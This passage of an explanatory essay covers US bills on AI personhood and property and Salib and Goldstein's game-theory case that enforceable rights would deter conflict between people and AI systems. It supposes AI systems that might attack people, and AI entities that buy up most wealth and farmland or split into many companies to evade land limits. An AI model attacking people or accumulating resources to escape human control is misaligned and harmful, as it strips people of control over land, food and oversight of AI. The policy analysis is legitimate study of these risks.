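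The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court. The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March, but the bill was not among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers counted in September.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals with property much more directly. It would stop AI systems from owning or controlling real estate, bank accounts or any other property. Anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. AI systems also could not serve as company directors, officers or managers.

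The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on 9 November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. Ohio bills lapse when the two-year session ends, so the sponsor would then have to reintroduce the bill.

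### Why AI systems might keep the peace if they owned something

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because these rights would make people safer. They begin with a situation in which people and capable AI systems have different goals and each side fears that the other will strike first. The invented payoffs below illustrate this situation, and each pair lists people's result first.

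| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would prefer peace, which would give them 3 each. A promise from people not to shut AI systems down would not help much, because people would still gain by breaking it.

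Trade can change this. If each side expects to gain g from years of exchange, peace is worth 3 + g to each. If g is more than 2, a side that expects the other to keep the peace does better to keep it too. But an AI system has little reason to work for pay if its owner can take the money back and no court will hear its complaint. This is why Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have enforceable rights.

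Each side still has to trust the other. Let p be the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping it yields p(3 + g) on average, and attacking yields 5p + (1 − p). Peace is the better choice when

p > 1 / (g − 1)

Each side needs to think peace is at least one-third likely if g is 4, and at least one-half likely if g is 3. If g is 2 or less, no amount of trust is enough.

The argument therefore weakens if people have less and less to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI system short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could save its chips for work it values more. Critics answer that the system could build cheaper machines to do the maintenance. Salib and Goldstein concede that profitable trade might eventually end, but expect it to last longer than most people assume.

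### Whether AI systems would come to own everything

If AI systems could own property, they might buy up nearly all of it. Suppose they start with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 20% a year, while people spend much of their income and their wealth grows by 5%. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 34 years and 99% after about 69.

People's wealth would have grown nearly thirtyfold over those 69 years, so they would not be poor in the ordinary sense. The core of Salib and Goldstein's answer to the objection is that a small share of an enormous economy could still make people very rich by today's standards.

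This answer doesn't work for farmland, because the amount of it barely changes. Total wealth in the example grows nearly 3,000-fold. If land prices kept pace, people's wealth would buy only a hundredth as much land as before. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, and 1% of it would feed roughly 115 million people at 0.13 hectares each. People could keep more than 1% by holding land instead of other assets, but they would have to keep refusing ever larger offers.

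AI systems could have property rights without being allowed to buy farms. AI Frontiers opposes broad bans on personhood but suggests that narrower ones, such as a ban on AI voting or access to the stock market, would address particular dangers better. A ban on AI systems owning farmland would be similarly narrow. They could still earn money and buy chips, electricity and most other things, so they would keep most of the gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on. The ban would reduce those gains substantially only if AI systems badly needed land that people were farming.

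### Companies that AI systems run

A ban on AI ownership would be easy to avoid if an AI could run a company that owned the land. Idaho's ban expressly preserves the legal status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey, who argued that the ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated by AI. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not address whether something that is not a legal person can run a company.

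A law proposed in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would openly permit this. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed type of company through which an AI agent could own property, sign contracts and be sued, within a supervised trial. The company would need only one human, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026). The proposal was still under consideration on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) reported on it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

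If it passed, an AI-run company from Delaware might try to buy a farm in Idaho. Idaho's exception covers entities the state recognised before July 2022, so a court might have to decide whether the exception includes a new kind of company from another state. That question wouldn't arise for an ordinary company whose human director approved whatever an AI system recommended.

Limiting how much land each company may own would not help much. In an abstract that appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many of them. Zucca is concerned with who pays for accidents, but owners could get around a land limit in the same way. If each company could own 100 hectares, 1,000 companies running on the same AI model could own 100,000.

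Ohio's bill would close part of this gap by keeping AI systems out of management. But it allows a company to be the "owner" responsible for an AI system, so the company could still hold land that the system had chosen and farmed. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes AI personhood and discusses the danger of "machine corporations". It recommends control by natural persons (human beings), registration, and decisions that people can read, among other measures.

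A ban on AI ownership would still affect who receives the income. If human shareholders own the company, the rent from its fields goes to them, and they can buy food with it. But they may be unable to grow any themselves if the AI system makes every decision and runs every machine. Keeping farms human-held would take a rule about who works the land, like the ones in Nebraska and Switzerland. Such a rule might be easier to enforce than one about ownership, because inspectors could ask the farmer to plough and sow a field with the AI systems switched off.
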